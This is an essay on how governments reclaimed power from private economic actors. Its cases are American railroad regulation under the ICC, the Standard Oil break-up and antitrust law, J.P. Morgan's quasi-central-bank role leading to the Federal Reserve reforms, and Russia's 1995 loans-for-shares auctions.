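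After almost three years of litigation, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on 24 May 1897, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, that the Commission had no implied power to fix rates and so could not issue its order. The justices reasoned that several states had plainly given their commissions this power and Congress had not. The Commission could still declare a past rate unreasonable, but the railroad could then replace it with one a few cents lower, and the shipper would have to start again.

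The short-haul rule lost most of its force in November of the same year. The Act banned charging more for a shorter haul only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Merchants in Troy, Alabama, complained that freight to their town cost more than freight that went through it to Montgomery. In *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that competition at the farther town could make the circumstances different. Railroads cut their long-haul rates mainly where they had competitors, so this exception covered most of the cases the rule was meant for. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, wrote that the Court had left the Commission without authority "to do anything of an effective character". An encyclopedia entry on the two rulings, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, credits the Commission with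 one successful appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. Textbooks usually give a similar tally for 1887 to 1905, with the railroads winning fifteen of sixteen cases.

In 1903 the Commission wrote that it "has no power to determine what rate is reasonable". It devoted much of its effort to collecting statistics. Railroads also ignored rulings that went against them. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an association of railroads west of the Missouri River had broken the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 by agreeing on rates. The Commission reported five years later that such associations carried on as before and that it was hard to see how railroads could run without them.

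Ely puts the final responsibility on Congress, and the dates support him. Both of the 1897 rulings on the Act rested on its wording rather than on the Constitution, so Congress could have reversed either with a short amendment. It took nine years to respond to the first and almost thirteen to respond to the second. Congress had shown that it could act when it wanted to in 1893, when it required automatic brakes and couplers on freight trains. That year 1,567 trainmen died at work. The Federal Bar Association (2015) dates the Commission's authority over rail safety from the same year.

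### The Acts of 1903, 1906 and 1910

The Elkins Act of February 1903 made it an offence to depart from a published rate, and punished shippers who took rebates as well as railroads that gave them. The Pennsylvania Railroad supported the Act because rebates to powerful customers were costing the railroads money. The Act still left the Commission without the power to limit published rates.

In December 1905, President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to let the Interstate Commerce Commission set maximum railroad rates. His government had already used antitrust law to break up Northern Securities, a railroad holding company, but competition did not guarantee farmers a fair rate. The Hepburn Act, which became law on 29 June 1906, let the Commission set a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing, and its orders took effect unless a court stopped them. Previously, the Commission had to sue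 a railroad that ignored an order. Under the act, the railroad had to obey or challenge the order in court, and it risked a fine of $5,000 for each day it did neither. Congress set no standard for a reasonable maximum, as Gordon points out in *Hepburn Act*, so judges could still strike down a rate that denied the owners a fair return. But judges became less willing to intervene. In a 1910 case about the supply of coal cars, the Supreme Court refused to replace the Commission's view of what was wise with its own.

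The Mann-Elkins Act of June 1910 revived the rule on short hauls by removing the phrase about similar circumstances. It also let the Commission suspend a rate increase while it investigated, and it made the railroad prove that the increase was reasonable. In February 1911 the Commission used the new power to refuse general rate increases requested by railroads in the East and West, and the companies dropped them.

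That refusal is good evidence of effective control, because the companies obeyed it even though they badly wanted the money. A date of 1906 is also defensible, since the Hepburn Act put the burden of going to court on the railroads. Effective control therefore came 19 to 24 years after the statute of 1887. For the date when the railroads gained their power, around 1870, when Midwestern legislatures began to treat railroad rates as a public problem, is more reasonable than 1862, because the line to the Pacific did not open until 1869. That gives a total lag of 36 to 41 years, of which the response time of 102 days is a tiny part.

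### The government runs the trains, 1917 to 1920

The United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. Railroad executives formed a board to coordinate their traffic voluntarily, but each company still depended on its own earnings, and the ban on pooling was still in force. By the autumn, loaded freight cars were queued outside the Atlantic ports because ships could not take the goods fast enough, while other parts of the country were short of cars. Early in December the Commission urged Congress to have the network run as a single system. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would take over the railroads, which it did at noon on the 28th.

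Wilson took control of the railroads without a new statute, using a clause in the army appropriations act of 29 August 1916 that allowed the president to take over any transport system in time of war. This was a standing power, meaning legal authority that exists before a crisis. He acted less than nine months after the declaration of war and about three weeks after the Commission's advice. In March 1918, after the seizure, Congress promised the owners a yearly payment equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. This gave them less reason to fight the seizure than an order to cut their rates would have.

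William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the railroads as director general while the government temporarily had full control of the companies. He shared out locomotives and cars without regard to which company owned them. In 1918 he raised freight rates by about a quarter, although the Commission, which regulated rates, had refused the private owners most of a 15 per cent increase the year before.

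Railroad unions wanted the government to buy the network and share its management with the workers. Congress rejected this and returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of government control. The Transportation Act, which Wilson signed on 28 February, widened the Commission's powers, allowing it to set minimum as well as maximum rates and to approve pools. Congress also told it to aim for rates that would earn the industry as a whole a fair return.

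### Whom regulation served

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it was set up to control. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that serving the industry was close to the original intention of railroad regulation. On his account, managers could not hold their pools together because the members kept cheating, so they turned to the federal government to do it for them.

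By the late 1880s some railroad executives wanted federal enforcement. Charles Francis Adams, the president of the Union Pacific, said that his industry's way of doing business rested on "lying, cheating, and stealing". In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. After 1897 the railroads asked Congress to make pooling agreements enforceable in court, and by 1899 the Commission was inclined to agree that competition needed limits.

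Other historians disagree with Kolko about who benefited from regulation. In a survey of the dispute, Strub contrasts him with Robert Harbeson, who thought the Commission served the public interest, and Lee Benson, who thought New York merchants had shaped federal policy for their own benefit. Albro Martin blamed an ill-informed public for pushing politicians into regulation. He held that by refusing rate increases after 1906, the Commission deprived the railroads of capital they needed. If so, it harmed the industry more than it served it. By October 1915 receivers were running 41,988 miles of railroad, perhaps a sixth of the network. Some of those companies had borrowed recklessly or built lines that nobody needed, so the refusals were at most part of the cause.

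The main problem with Kolko's argument that the railroads wanted federal regulation is how they behaved. The Act of 1887 banned pools, although legal pooling was what managers most wanted from a federal law, and the companies then spent nearly twenty years fighting the Commission in court. His account fits the Act of 1920 much better, because it allowed pools and told the regulator to look after the industry's income. In 1948 Congress went further and exempted rate agreements between companies from antitrust law if the Commission approved them. Some managers probably wanted federal regulation from the start, but they had to wait decades for the kind they wanted.

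Novak (2023), in *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*, treats the Commission as a step towards democratic control of business and a model for regulating other industries. He quotes reformers who feared private monopoly as a threat to self-government, including Henry Carter Adams, the Commission's statistician. The reformers' sincerity doesn't show how well the regulation worked. In his essay for Kearney and colleagues, Merrill argues that filing rates with the Commission mostly gave the public an illusion of control, because almost all the filings piled up unread. He also credits the system with ending secret rebates, which were among the main abuses that had angered people.

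Regulatory capture makes effective control harder to judge. In 1890 the Commission was too weak to make a railroad obey. By 1950 it could, but it might have been using its authority on behalf of the companies. The state had reclaimed power in both senses of the definition used here only while officials were willing to use it against the industry's wishes, as they did in 1911.

### The cost of strong regulation

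Economists later accused the Commission of slowing innovation. In 1961 the Southern Railroad developed a grain car that held 100 tons, four times the standard load, and that would have cut costs by 60 per cent. The Commission refused to allow it because it would hurt businesses that competed with the railroads. Langlois (2021), in *An Elephants' Graveyard*, reports that approval took four years of litigation. A railroad wanted the change, so this was not capture by the railroads.

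Langlois also blames the Commission for freezing nineteenth-century accounting methods in place, but he sees other causes of the railroads' troubles. Federal highways helped the trucks that took their best traffic, and union rules kept firemen on trains that no longer had boilers to stoke. After the Staggers Rail Act of 1980 freed most rates, freight carried per employee rose from two million ton-miles to 7.5 million by 1998, and Congress abolished the Commission in the mid-1990s. Part of the recovery came from federal money spent on the railroads during the 1970s, when the government again took over bankrupt lines in the Northeast.

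## The industrial trusts, 1870 to 1914

Some of the railroads' biggest customers became monopolies themselves, and no commission supervised them. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mostly into kerosene for lamps. Lamoreaux (2019) writes in *The Problem of Bigness* that Standard's share of the petroleum industry rose from about 4 per cent to 90 per cent during the 1870s.

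Much of that rise came from one episode in 1872. A group of railroads planned to give chosen refiners a discount on their own oil and a payment on every barrel their competitors shipped. Oil producers protested so fiercely that the plan never took effect, but for several months refiners left out of the plan seemed likely to fail. During those months most of Rockefeller's rivals in Cleveland sold out to him, at prices they thought too low. Standard was then large enough to get discounts from the railroads on its own.

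Customers benefited from this, at least at first. The price of kerosene fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s, much faster than prices in general. Standard's power was over oil producers and rival refiners. The journalist Ida Tarbell wrote in *The History of the Standard Oil Company* that once a Standard pipeline took a producer's oil, Rockefeller "can decide who is to have it". This quasi-sovereign power was weaker than the East India Company's, or even a prairie railroad's, since nobody had to buy kerosene from Standard to eat. Reformers still described it in the language of government. Senator John Sherman of Ohio told Congress in 1890 that Americans "should not submit to an autocrat of trade".

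### How a trust worked, and how it moved to New Jersey

Ohio, like most states, did not let one corporation own shares in another, so Standard could not directly hold the companies it had bought. Its lawyers found a way round the rule in January 1882. The owners of forty companies gave their shares to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates that entitled them to a portion of the combined profits. The trustees voted all the shares, so they could run all forty businesses even though none of the companies owned another on paper. Whisky, sugar, lead and cottonseed oil producers formed similar combinations, and people were soon calling any very large business a trust, whether or not it had trustees.

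Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to dissolve Standard of Ohio. Marcus Hanna, a Republican organiser, warned him in a letter that the case was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. Watson persisted, and on 2 March 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court declared the trust agreement void and ordered the company to withdraw from it, but let the company keep its charter.

According to the federal government's complaint, summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911), the trustees transferred the shares of 64 of the 84 companies they had controlled to the other 20, which they, their families and their associates virtually owned. The government said that Ohio brought contempt proceedings in 1897 on the ground that the trust still existed, and that in 1899 Standard put its companies under a New Jersey company, which issued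 about $97 million of its own stock in exchange for shares in the others.

New Jersey had rewritten its corporation law in 1889 to let companies own stock in other companies, according to American Heritage's *We Want To Stop It* (2024), and corporations hurried to register there. The New Jersey company was a holding company, which exists mainly to own others, and it could do openly what the trustees had done through certificates. Ohio had won its case, but its main power over companies was its control of the charters it granted, which was of little use against a firm chartered in a more permissive state. State suits against the trusts dwindled as one combination after another made the same move.

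### A federal law that went mostly unused

By then Congress had passed a national law, the Sherman Antitrust Act of 2 July 1890. It made it a crime to form any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade between states, or to monopolise such trade. It also let the government ask a court to stop violations. Congress did not define restraint of trade, leaving judges to take its meaning from older English and American decisions.

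In 1895 the Supreme Court greatly narrowed the Sherman Act in *United States v. E. C. Knight*. A sugar company had bought its main remaining rivals and controlled nearly all the country's sugar refining. The justices held that manufacturing was not commerce, so Congress's power over trade between states did not extend to a merger of manufacturers. Two years later, in *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association*, they ruled that competitors who agreed on prices did break the law. Together, the rulings gave firms that wanted to stop competing a reason to merge.

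Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms merged with competitors to form nearly 160 combinations. Lamoreaux conservatively estimates that a third of these started out with more than 70 per cent of their market. The Sherman Act of 1890 may have helped to cause this wave of monopolies, although it was meant to prevent them.

It is debatable how much the judges were to blame. Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2020), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, point out that the facts in *Knight* were unusually bad for the government and that a better-chosen case might well have succeeded. The administration of William McKinley, president from 1897, never brought a case against an industrial merger. His attorneys general said that *Knight* prevented them from doing so, but they also worked for a president whose campaign Hanna had run and Standard Oil had supported with $250,000. Congress was no more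 eager to act, and nearly all of the 45 antitrust bills its members proposed between 1881 and 1901 failed, usually in committee.

### A new president and the Northern Securities case

An anarchist shot President McKinley on 6 September 1901. His vice-president, Theodore Roosevelt, had attacked the trusts as governor of New York, and investors were alarmed. Shares on the New York Stock Exchange fell by 6.2 per cent on average, and shares in companies that had recently merged fell by another 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

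A shooting might depress share prices for many reasons, including fear of more anarchists, but the evidence here is unusually good because McKinley seemed to recover. Three days after the shooting, his doctors predicted a full recovery, and prices regained most of the loss. A week after the shooting, the doctors announced that he was close to death, and prices fell again. Nothing about anarchism had changed in the meantime, so investors were probably reacting to the prospect of Roosevelt. He became president on 14 September with the same Congress, courts and attorney general, Philander Knox.

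Five months later Knox announced a suit, prepared in secret, against Northern Securities, a holding company that the banker J.P. Morgan had created to combine competing railroads. Morgan went to Washington and told Roosevelt to "send your man to my man and they can fix it up", which was how such matters had usually been settled. Knox replied that the government did not want to fix it up but to "stop it". The shares that had fallen most on the bad news about McKinley's health again fell more than others. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four.

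The Sherman Act had been law for eleven years but had lacked a president willing to use it against a merger. Roosevelt needed no new statute to do so, though he repeatedly asked Congress for more power and got little. The main exception was the Bureau of Corporations, created in 1903 to investigate large firms and publish its findings. Roosevelt overcame opposition to the bureau by releasing a telegram in which Standard Oil executives lobbied against it.

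### The suit against Standard Oil

The government sued Standard on 15 November 1906, naming 71 companies and partnerships and seven individuals. Lawyers took evidence for more than a year and a half. The record came to twenty-three volumes and about 12,000 pages, which Chief Justice Edward White called "a jungle of conflicting testimony". Four federal judges found against the company on 20 November 1909. Standard appealed, and the Supreme Court heard arguments twice before upholding the decision on 15 May 1911.

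Standard's best argument was that there was no competition to restore. Its lawyers said that its companies had always had the same owners, who had set up most of the important ones as branches of a single business. They argued that putting the companies under one New Jersey company was therefore not a conspiracy, because the owners were only reorganizing their own property.

White answered that collecting so many companies under one owner suggested an intention to dominate the industry, and that Standard's methods of driving out rivals proved it. He also announced a "rule of reason", under which the Act forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade. Price-fixing agreements remained illegal in themselves, but a large company broke the law only if it had used its power to exclude others. White did not try to measure whether customers had paid too much. Lamoreaux thinks later lawyers misunderstood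 the rule of reason when they read it as a test of harm to consumers.

*United States vs. Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and Others* (U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 1911) ordered the company broken up. It barred the parent from voting its shares in 37 subsidiaries or receiving dividends from them. It also banned trustees, liquidating certificates and any similar device, so that Standard could not repeat what it had done in Ohio. The Supreme Court extended the time to comply from thirty days to at least six months. It also struck out a ban on the companies' interstate trade while they separated, because the public might suffer if the oil stopped.

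Standard distributed the shares within the six months, which ended on 21 December 1911. If it gained its power around 1880, Congress took ten years to pass a law and the government took another 21 to make the company obey it. The total lag was about 31 years, of which litigation took only five.

### Whether the market got there first

Standard's hold on the industry had loosened before the judges acted. Tarbell reported that in 1898 the company made about 20 million of the country's 24 million barrels of petroleum products, or 83 per cent. A third of the rest came from Tidewater, in which Standard had a large minority stake and with which it had a long-standing arrangement. Economic historians usually put Standard's share of refining capacity in 1911 at about 64 per cent. These percentages measure slightly different things, and *A New Gilded Age?* (Rincon-Cruz 2021), a sceptical Hoover Institution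 paper on antitrust, dates the 90 per cent peak to 1890 instead of the 1870s. There is little doubt, though, that Standard's share fell.

The main cause was the discovery of new oil fields. Standard had built its position on pipelines and refineries that served the eastern fields. After 1900 drillers opened enormous fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California, and companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up around them. Standard built and bought in the new fields too, but it could no longer buy out every competitor. Demand was also moving from kerosene to petrol for cars.

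Many of the other combinations declined without court action. When they raised prices, new firms entered the market and took their customers. One study of 136 powerful mergers found that 37 per cent failed completely and only 44 per cent could count as successes by 1932.

The break-up served a purpose, although it came late and Standard's share might have shrunk further without it. The company still had almost two-thirds of the industry after thirty years of decline, and a falling market share gives the public no control over what a firm does with the business it keeps. Standard's loss to Gulf and Texaco also depended on where the oil was. If the big discoveries had been in Pennsylvania, Standard would probably already have had pipelines there.

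### Journalists, reformers and an election

The action against the trusts began without a famine or bank failure, and Rincon-Cruz argues that the press took the place of such a crisis. He says federal intervention in leading industries follows shifts in public opinion driven by the media. Henry Demarest Lloyd attacked Standard in *The Atlantic* in 1881, and Tarbell's history, which began as a series in *McClure's Magazine* in November 1902, turned the public against Rockefeller. Rincon-Cruz says politicians then responded to the anger rather than to solid facts about competition. He cites the economist John McGee, who went through the trial record and found that Standard had not sold below cost to ruin its rivals. In internal letters, Standard forbade its agents to take losses.

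The dates fit this explanation poorly. Tarbell's first instalment appeared nine months after the Northern Securities announcement, and more than a year after investors had marked down the merged companies. Lloyd's article came nine years before the Sherman Act. Both parties had condemned monopolies in their 1900 platforms, as Rincon-Cruz himself notes, so opinion had turned before Tarbell's series began. Her work may better explain why the government chose Standard as a target in 1906, two years after the series finished.

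McGee's finding is also narrower than Rincon-Cruz suggests, because selling below cost was only one of the charges against Standard. Lamoreaux relies on work by the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, who found that Standard owed its rapid rise more to railroad rebates than to any early advantage in efficiency, since its refineries were already bigger than they needed to be to keep costs down. Tarbell was also less one-sided than Rincon-Cruz implies. She wrote a chapter on how well Rockefeller and his colleagues ran the business, which The Observatory reprinted as *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, though she thought special privileges had decided the outcome.

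Novak gives a broad antimonopoly movement the role that Rincon-Cruz gives the press, and calls it the "triggering mechanism" for the whole growth of American business regulation. In 1886 the economist Arthur Hadley proposed that the public's right to regulate railroads should extend to factories with a monopoly. More than a dozen states passed antitrust laws before Congress did, and about thirty had passed them by 1908. A lawyer who compiled a digest that year found over 450 court cases and almost 700 authors on the subject. On this view, Lloyd and Tarbell were writing for people who already cared about monopoly. According to the preface to Tarbell's book, the editors of *McClure's* wanted to deal with "the trust question" and then looked for a company to illustrate it, which supports this view.

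Novak's account better explains why the Sherman Act existed, since one magazine article would not have led state legislators to pass a dozen laws. But a movement that was strong in 1890 and still strong in 1908 can't explain why the government left the mergers alone in 1899 and challenged one in 1902. The change of president best explains the timing, and neither journalists nor reformers brought that about. McKinley's death was the trigger in the sense used here, and the response time was five months. It was an unusual trigger because it revealed nothing new about the trusts.

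The 1912 election mattered more to the laws of 1914. Many reformers welcomed the break-up but disliked the rule of reason, because they could not see how a restraint of trade could be reasonable. In 1912 a jury acquitted the directors of a company through which the three largest meatpackers had steadied prices for a decade. The trusts became a leading issue in that year's presidential campaign. Roosevelt, now running for a third party, wanted a federal commission to supervise big firms, while Woodrow Wilson, advised by the lawyer Louis Brandeis, talked of restoring competition. Wilson won, and the Democrats won both the Senate and the House.

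Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act in September 1914 and the Clayton Act in October, more than three years after the Standard ruling. The Clayton Act banned mergers that would substantially lessen competition and specific practices such as charging different customers different prices to hurt a rival. The Federal Trade Commission Act created a commission to police "unfair methods of competition" and left it to decide what those were. Most of the votes were lopsided, and both parties had agreed on the need for an agency and clearer rules, so the 1912 election probably had more effect on the timing and details of the laws than on whether Congress would act.

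### What the break-up changed

After the breakup, the same shareholders still owned the Standard Oil companies. The court let the parent company distribute its subsidiaries' shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so Rockefeller exchanged a large stake in one company for a large stake in each of more than thirty. According to the government, Standard had also divided the country into sales districts, with each subsidiary keeping to its own. With the same owners and separate territories, the companies had little reason to start competing in 1912, even though the decree forbade them to agree on prices.

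Popular histories usually say that shares in most of the successors doubled in value within a year or so, making Rockefeller much richer than before. The rise is weak evidence for either of the conclusions readers draw from it, that the break-up failed or that smaller companies are better run, because car ownership was growing fast and investors could now see the accounts of businesses that Standard had kept under one roof. Baker and colleagues review a 1977 study of the forced dissolution of trusts, part of a literature that often finds modest to negligible effects on share prices. They caution that investors had usually anticipated such events, so the price had already moved. The rise does show that breaking up a company need not destroy its value, which removes one common reason for leaving it alone.

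The ruling may have had more effect on firms the government never broke up. The meatpackers had grown large by shipping chilled beef from the Midwest in refrigerated railroad cars, and by 1887 four of them supplied about 85 per cent of the beef that crossed state lines as fresh carcasses. They then turned to fixing prices. In 1902 the Justice Department won an injunction against their cartel, but the three largest soon set up a joint company, and for about a decade prosecutors failed to stop it. In 1905 the Bureau of Corporations largely cleared them, and a court then refused to let prosecutors use the Bureau's data. Yet the day after a jury acquitted their directors in 1912, the three owners announced that they would dissolve the joint company. They had read the Standard decision, and after that they tried to grow by buying stockyards and wholesalers instead of colluding. In 1920 the Justice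 Department made them agree to sell the stockyards.

Large firms did not become less common. Government suits against U.S. Steel and International Harvester continued into the 1920s and failed, and scholars have found no clear trend in the biggest companies' share of the economy over the following decades. But after 1914 a company could no longer grow large by buying up all its competitors, as Rockefeller had, so firms invested in research, advertising and patents instead. The firms that did this successfully lasted. Two-thirds of the 100 largest companies of 1903 had closed or shrunk within two decades, while more than 90 per cent of the 100 largest of 1919 had at least kept the real value of their assets half a century later.

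Courts threw out most of the new commission's early complaints, and by the late 1920s, Lamoreaux writes, business interests had essentially captured it. By 1935 it was filing many more complaints and winning the great majority of those that went to court. Newspapers had meanwhile become less critical of big business. About three-quarters of their mentions of monopoly were unfavourable in the late nineteenth century, compared with a little over half from the 1920s on.

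## Financial oligarchs in the United States, Russia and China, 1895 to 2021

The New York banker J.P. Morgan, who financed several of the largest trusts, also twice did the work of a treasury or central bank. The United States had no central bank between 1836 and 1913. Humpage explains in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure* that, after two early national banks, the phrase "central bank" suggested monopoly and special privilege. The government therefore had to turn to private bankers in an emergency.

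### The gold contract of 1895

In the early 1890s the Treasury exchanged paper dollars for gold coin on demand. The law did not let it cancel the notes it took in, and because the government was running a deficit, it had to spend them again. People could therefore exchange the same note for gold several times. Congress, split between supporters of gold and silver money, would not let the Treasury borrow to cover the deficit. In 1894 the Treasury twice sold $50 million of bonds for gold, and both times people soon withdrew the gold with notes. In January 1895 alone they withdrew $45 million.

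On 8 February 1895 the Treasury secretary, John Carlisle, signed a contract with Morgan, the banker August Belmont and their London partners, who included the Rothschilds. *The Belmont-Morgan Syndicate as an Optimal Investment Banking Contract* (Garber and Grilli, 1985) reproduces the text. The bankers agreed to deliver 3.5 million ounces of gold coin, at least half of it from Europe, in return for $62.3 million of thirty-year bonds. They also agreed to do what they could to protect the Treasury from further withdrawals.

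The syndicate protected the Treasury's gold reserve in two ways. When people withdrew gold, the syndicate replaced it in exchange for paper notes, which paid no interest. It supplied an extra $25 million in gold this way. It also borrowed pounds in London and sold them in New York, so that people who owed money in Britain did not need to ship gold. A central bank defending a fixed exchange rate does much the same. Simon (1968), in *The Morgan-Belmont Syndicate of 1895 and Intervention in the Foreign-Exchange Market*, writes that for eight months the government "subcontracted" monetary stability to private businessmen.

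The syndicate paid $65.1 million for the bonds and resold them for $68.8 million, a gain of $3.7 million before its costs. The bankers had offered to accept a lower interest rate if the bonds promised repayment in gold instead of "coin", which could have meant silver, but Congress refused. According to Chest of Books' *Bond Issues*, an old finance textbook, the refusal cost taxpayers more than $16 million in interest. Garber and Grilli think the contract was a sensible bargain for both sides, because the bankers stood to lose heavily if the country left the gold standard.

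Gold withdrawals resumed once the contract expired, and the reserve, which had risen above $100 million, was below $50 million by the end of the year.

The bankers had a power that normally belongs to a state, but only because the state had hired them for a few months. Carlisle could hire them without a vote in Congress because an 1862 law let him buy coin with bonds on whatever terms he thought best.

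### Morgan decides in 1907

Morgan intervened in the panic of 1907 without being hired to. The panic began that October, after two speculators failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran first on the banks linked to the speculators and then on New York's trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did but kept about 5 per cent of them in cash, compared with 25 per cent at national banks. Most trust companies did not belong to the New York Clearing House, a private association that lent to member banks in trouble.

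*The Panic of 1907*, by Moen and Tallman, describes what happened to one trust company, the Knickerbocker. On Monday 21 October the Clearing House refused it a loan because it was not a member. It then turned to Morgan, who sent a young banker, Benjamin Strong, to examine its books. Strong could not tell in the time available whether it was solvent, so Morgan refused too. The next day the Knickerbocker paid out nearly $8 million and closed. The run spread to the Trust Company of America, and this time Morgan quickly provided money.

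The interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers rose from 9.5 per cent to 70 per cent on the day Knickerbocker closed, and to 100 per cent two days later. Morgan kept the stock exchange open by collecting cash from large companies and banks and sending it to the trading floor. EBSCO's *Panic of 1907* credits his syndicate with acting as a central bank for three weeks. The Clearing House banks, rather than any public official, also decided to limit how much cash their depositors could withdraw.

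Morgan's power was much more fully quasi-sovereign in 1907 than in 1895. He decided which firms would get help, and those he refused had nobody to appeal to. Knickerbocker reopened the following March after raising $2.4 million of new capital, so he may have let a salvageable firm close. He also benefited from the panic, during which U.S. Steel, which he had put together, bought a competitor after President Roosevelt agreed not to object.

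### Six years to a central bank

Congress first responded with the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 30 May 1908, about seven months after Knickerbocker closed. It let banks issue emergency currency and created an eighteen-member commission, under Senator Nelson Aldrich, to study the monetary system. The Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls this response "feeble" and the currency provision a temporary palliative. That judgment is a bit harsh, because banks used the provision in August 1914, when war broke out in Europe and the new central bank had not yet opened.

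The commission visited the capitals of Europe and held hearings for three years. According to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*, the real drafting began in November 1910, at a secret meeting on Jekyll Island, Georgia. The bankers who attended used only first names and told people they were going duck hunting, because they expected the public to reject a plan that bankers had helped to write. The plan Aldrich presented was generous to the bankers. Its national association would have had a board of forty-six, with six members from the government, and would itself have proposed the three candidates from whom the government chose its head.

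The bankers' support helps to explain why a central bank followed this panic and not an earlier one. An earlier paper, Moen and Tallman (1999), points out that the trouble in 1907 lay in the trust companies, which the Clearing House did not control. The association's bankers had been able to manage panics among their own members, but now they saw more value in a central bank. (The two economists are less consistent about the damage. In 1999 they thought output had fallen less than in earlier panics, but by 2015 they ranked the slump second only to the Great Depression.)

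In 1912 a House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo of Louisiana began to investigate whether a few financiers formed a "money trust". National banks refused to supply information, citing a law that limited who could inspect them. According to the contents pages of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913), the House passed a bill to change that law, but the Senate did not, and the president would not order the bank regulator to get the information. The committee had to submit its report on 28 February 1913 with the inquiry unfinished.

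Morgan testified on 18 and 19 December 1912. In that testimony, published as the pamphlet *The Justification of Wall Street*, he doubted that he could carry any question through a board against the views of the other directors. The committee's majority did not accept this and reported a "vast and growing concentration of control of money and credit". Morgan died in March 1913.

The encyclopedia entry *Pujo Committee* says the committee's findings eventually led to the Federal Reserve Act. The findings probably affected who would control the new system more than whether there would be one, since Aldrich's plan was already before Congress. The Democrats had opposed that plan in their 1912 platform and then won the election. Like Aldrich, Carter Glass, who wrote the House bill, wanted bankers to have most of the authority. Woodrow Wilson insisted on a supervising board of presidential appointees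 because he believed neither Congress nor the public would accept less. Bankers got an advisory council and a large say in the eight to twelve regional Reserve Banks. Wilson signed the Act on 23 December 1913. An editorial in The Nation's *December 23, 1913* gave Christmas much of the credit for its passage.

The response time from the panic was a little over six years.

### Why it took a second crisis

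The Federal Reserve Act left it unclear who was in charge. Financial History (2016) describes the Washington board of 1913 as having "uncertain authority". Each of the twelve Reserve Banks had its own governor. The strongest bank was in New York, and its first governor was Benjamin Strong, whom Morgan had sent to examine Knickerbocker's books. Private bankers also kept their old role. When share prices collapsed on 24 October 1929, a group of them met at Morgan's firm and pooled money to buy stocks.

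The system failed badly in the Depression. Each Reserve Bank could decline to join the others in buying government bonds to put money into the economy. According to The Daily Economy's *Remaking the Fed*, disagreements among the Reserve Banks ended their cooperation in the summer of 1932 and deepened the fall in the money supply. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933.

Michigan closed its banks on 14 February 1933, and other states followed. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March, and in the early hours of 6 March he ordered every bank in the country to close. He relied on a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, a doubtful legal basis for closing American banks in peacetime. Congress took up and passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, after about forty minutes of debate in the House and before most members had seen a copy. The Act approved what Roosevelt had already done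 and let the government decide which banks were sound enough to reopen. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and customers brought much of their cash back.

The Banking Act of June 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, separated deposit banking from selling new securities. It also created federal deposit insurance and made the decisions of a committee of Reserve Bank governors binding on all twelve Reserve Banks. The Kansas City Fed's *The Political History of Central Banking in the United States* says the act also curbed the New York Reserve Bank, which had been trying to lead the whole system.

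Few of these reforms were new. The Pujo report included draft bills that would have barred national banks from underwriting securities, and it recommended limits on share manipulation and on buying stocks with borrowed money. Congress banned bankers from sitting on the boards of competing banks in 1914, but it did not adopt the other ideas for about twenty years. Passing them seems to have required a crisis, in this case a second crash and thousands of bank failures that weakened the industry's opposition.

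Marriner Eccles, a Utah banker, would not take charge of the Federal Reserve until he had a chance to rebuild it. Roosevelt signed the resulting Banking Act of 1935 on 23 August, according to Federal Reserve History. The Act gave the board in Washington a majority on the committee that bought and sold bonds, and formal authority over the Reserve Banks. The president appointed the board's members, but the Act also removed the Treasury secretary from the board, so Time was only partly right when it wrote the next year that the country now had, in practice, a central bank "under political control".

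If the bankers gained their power in 1895, the state took forty years to reclaim it. March 1933 is a defensible end date, since the banks stayed closed then on the president's orders. But 1935 is better, because he could not keep using an emergency order to run the money supply, and the Reserve Banks had been free to act independently only months before the closure.

### Russia's loans for shares

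Russia's government also turned to private bankers when its legislature blocked the usual sources of money. The government budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state companies in 1995, but by September it had raised only about $36 million because the Duma, the lower house of parliament, had banned the sale of stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that businessmen lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security.

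Treisman (2010) re-examined the figures in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*. Lenders received blocks of shares in twelve companies as collateral for loans of about $800 million to the Russian government. If the government had not repaid by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves. Euromoney's *Emerging markets* had reported at the start of 1996 that no one in Russia expected repayment.

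The first auction took place in the Siberian town of Surgut on a day when the local airport was closed, and the winner was the pension fund of the oil company whose shares were being auctioned. In other auctions, the winner was often a front company for the auctioneer. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group lent $159 million against 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos, a stake that the stock market valued at about $290 million.

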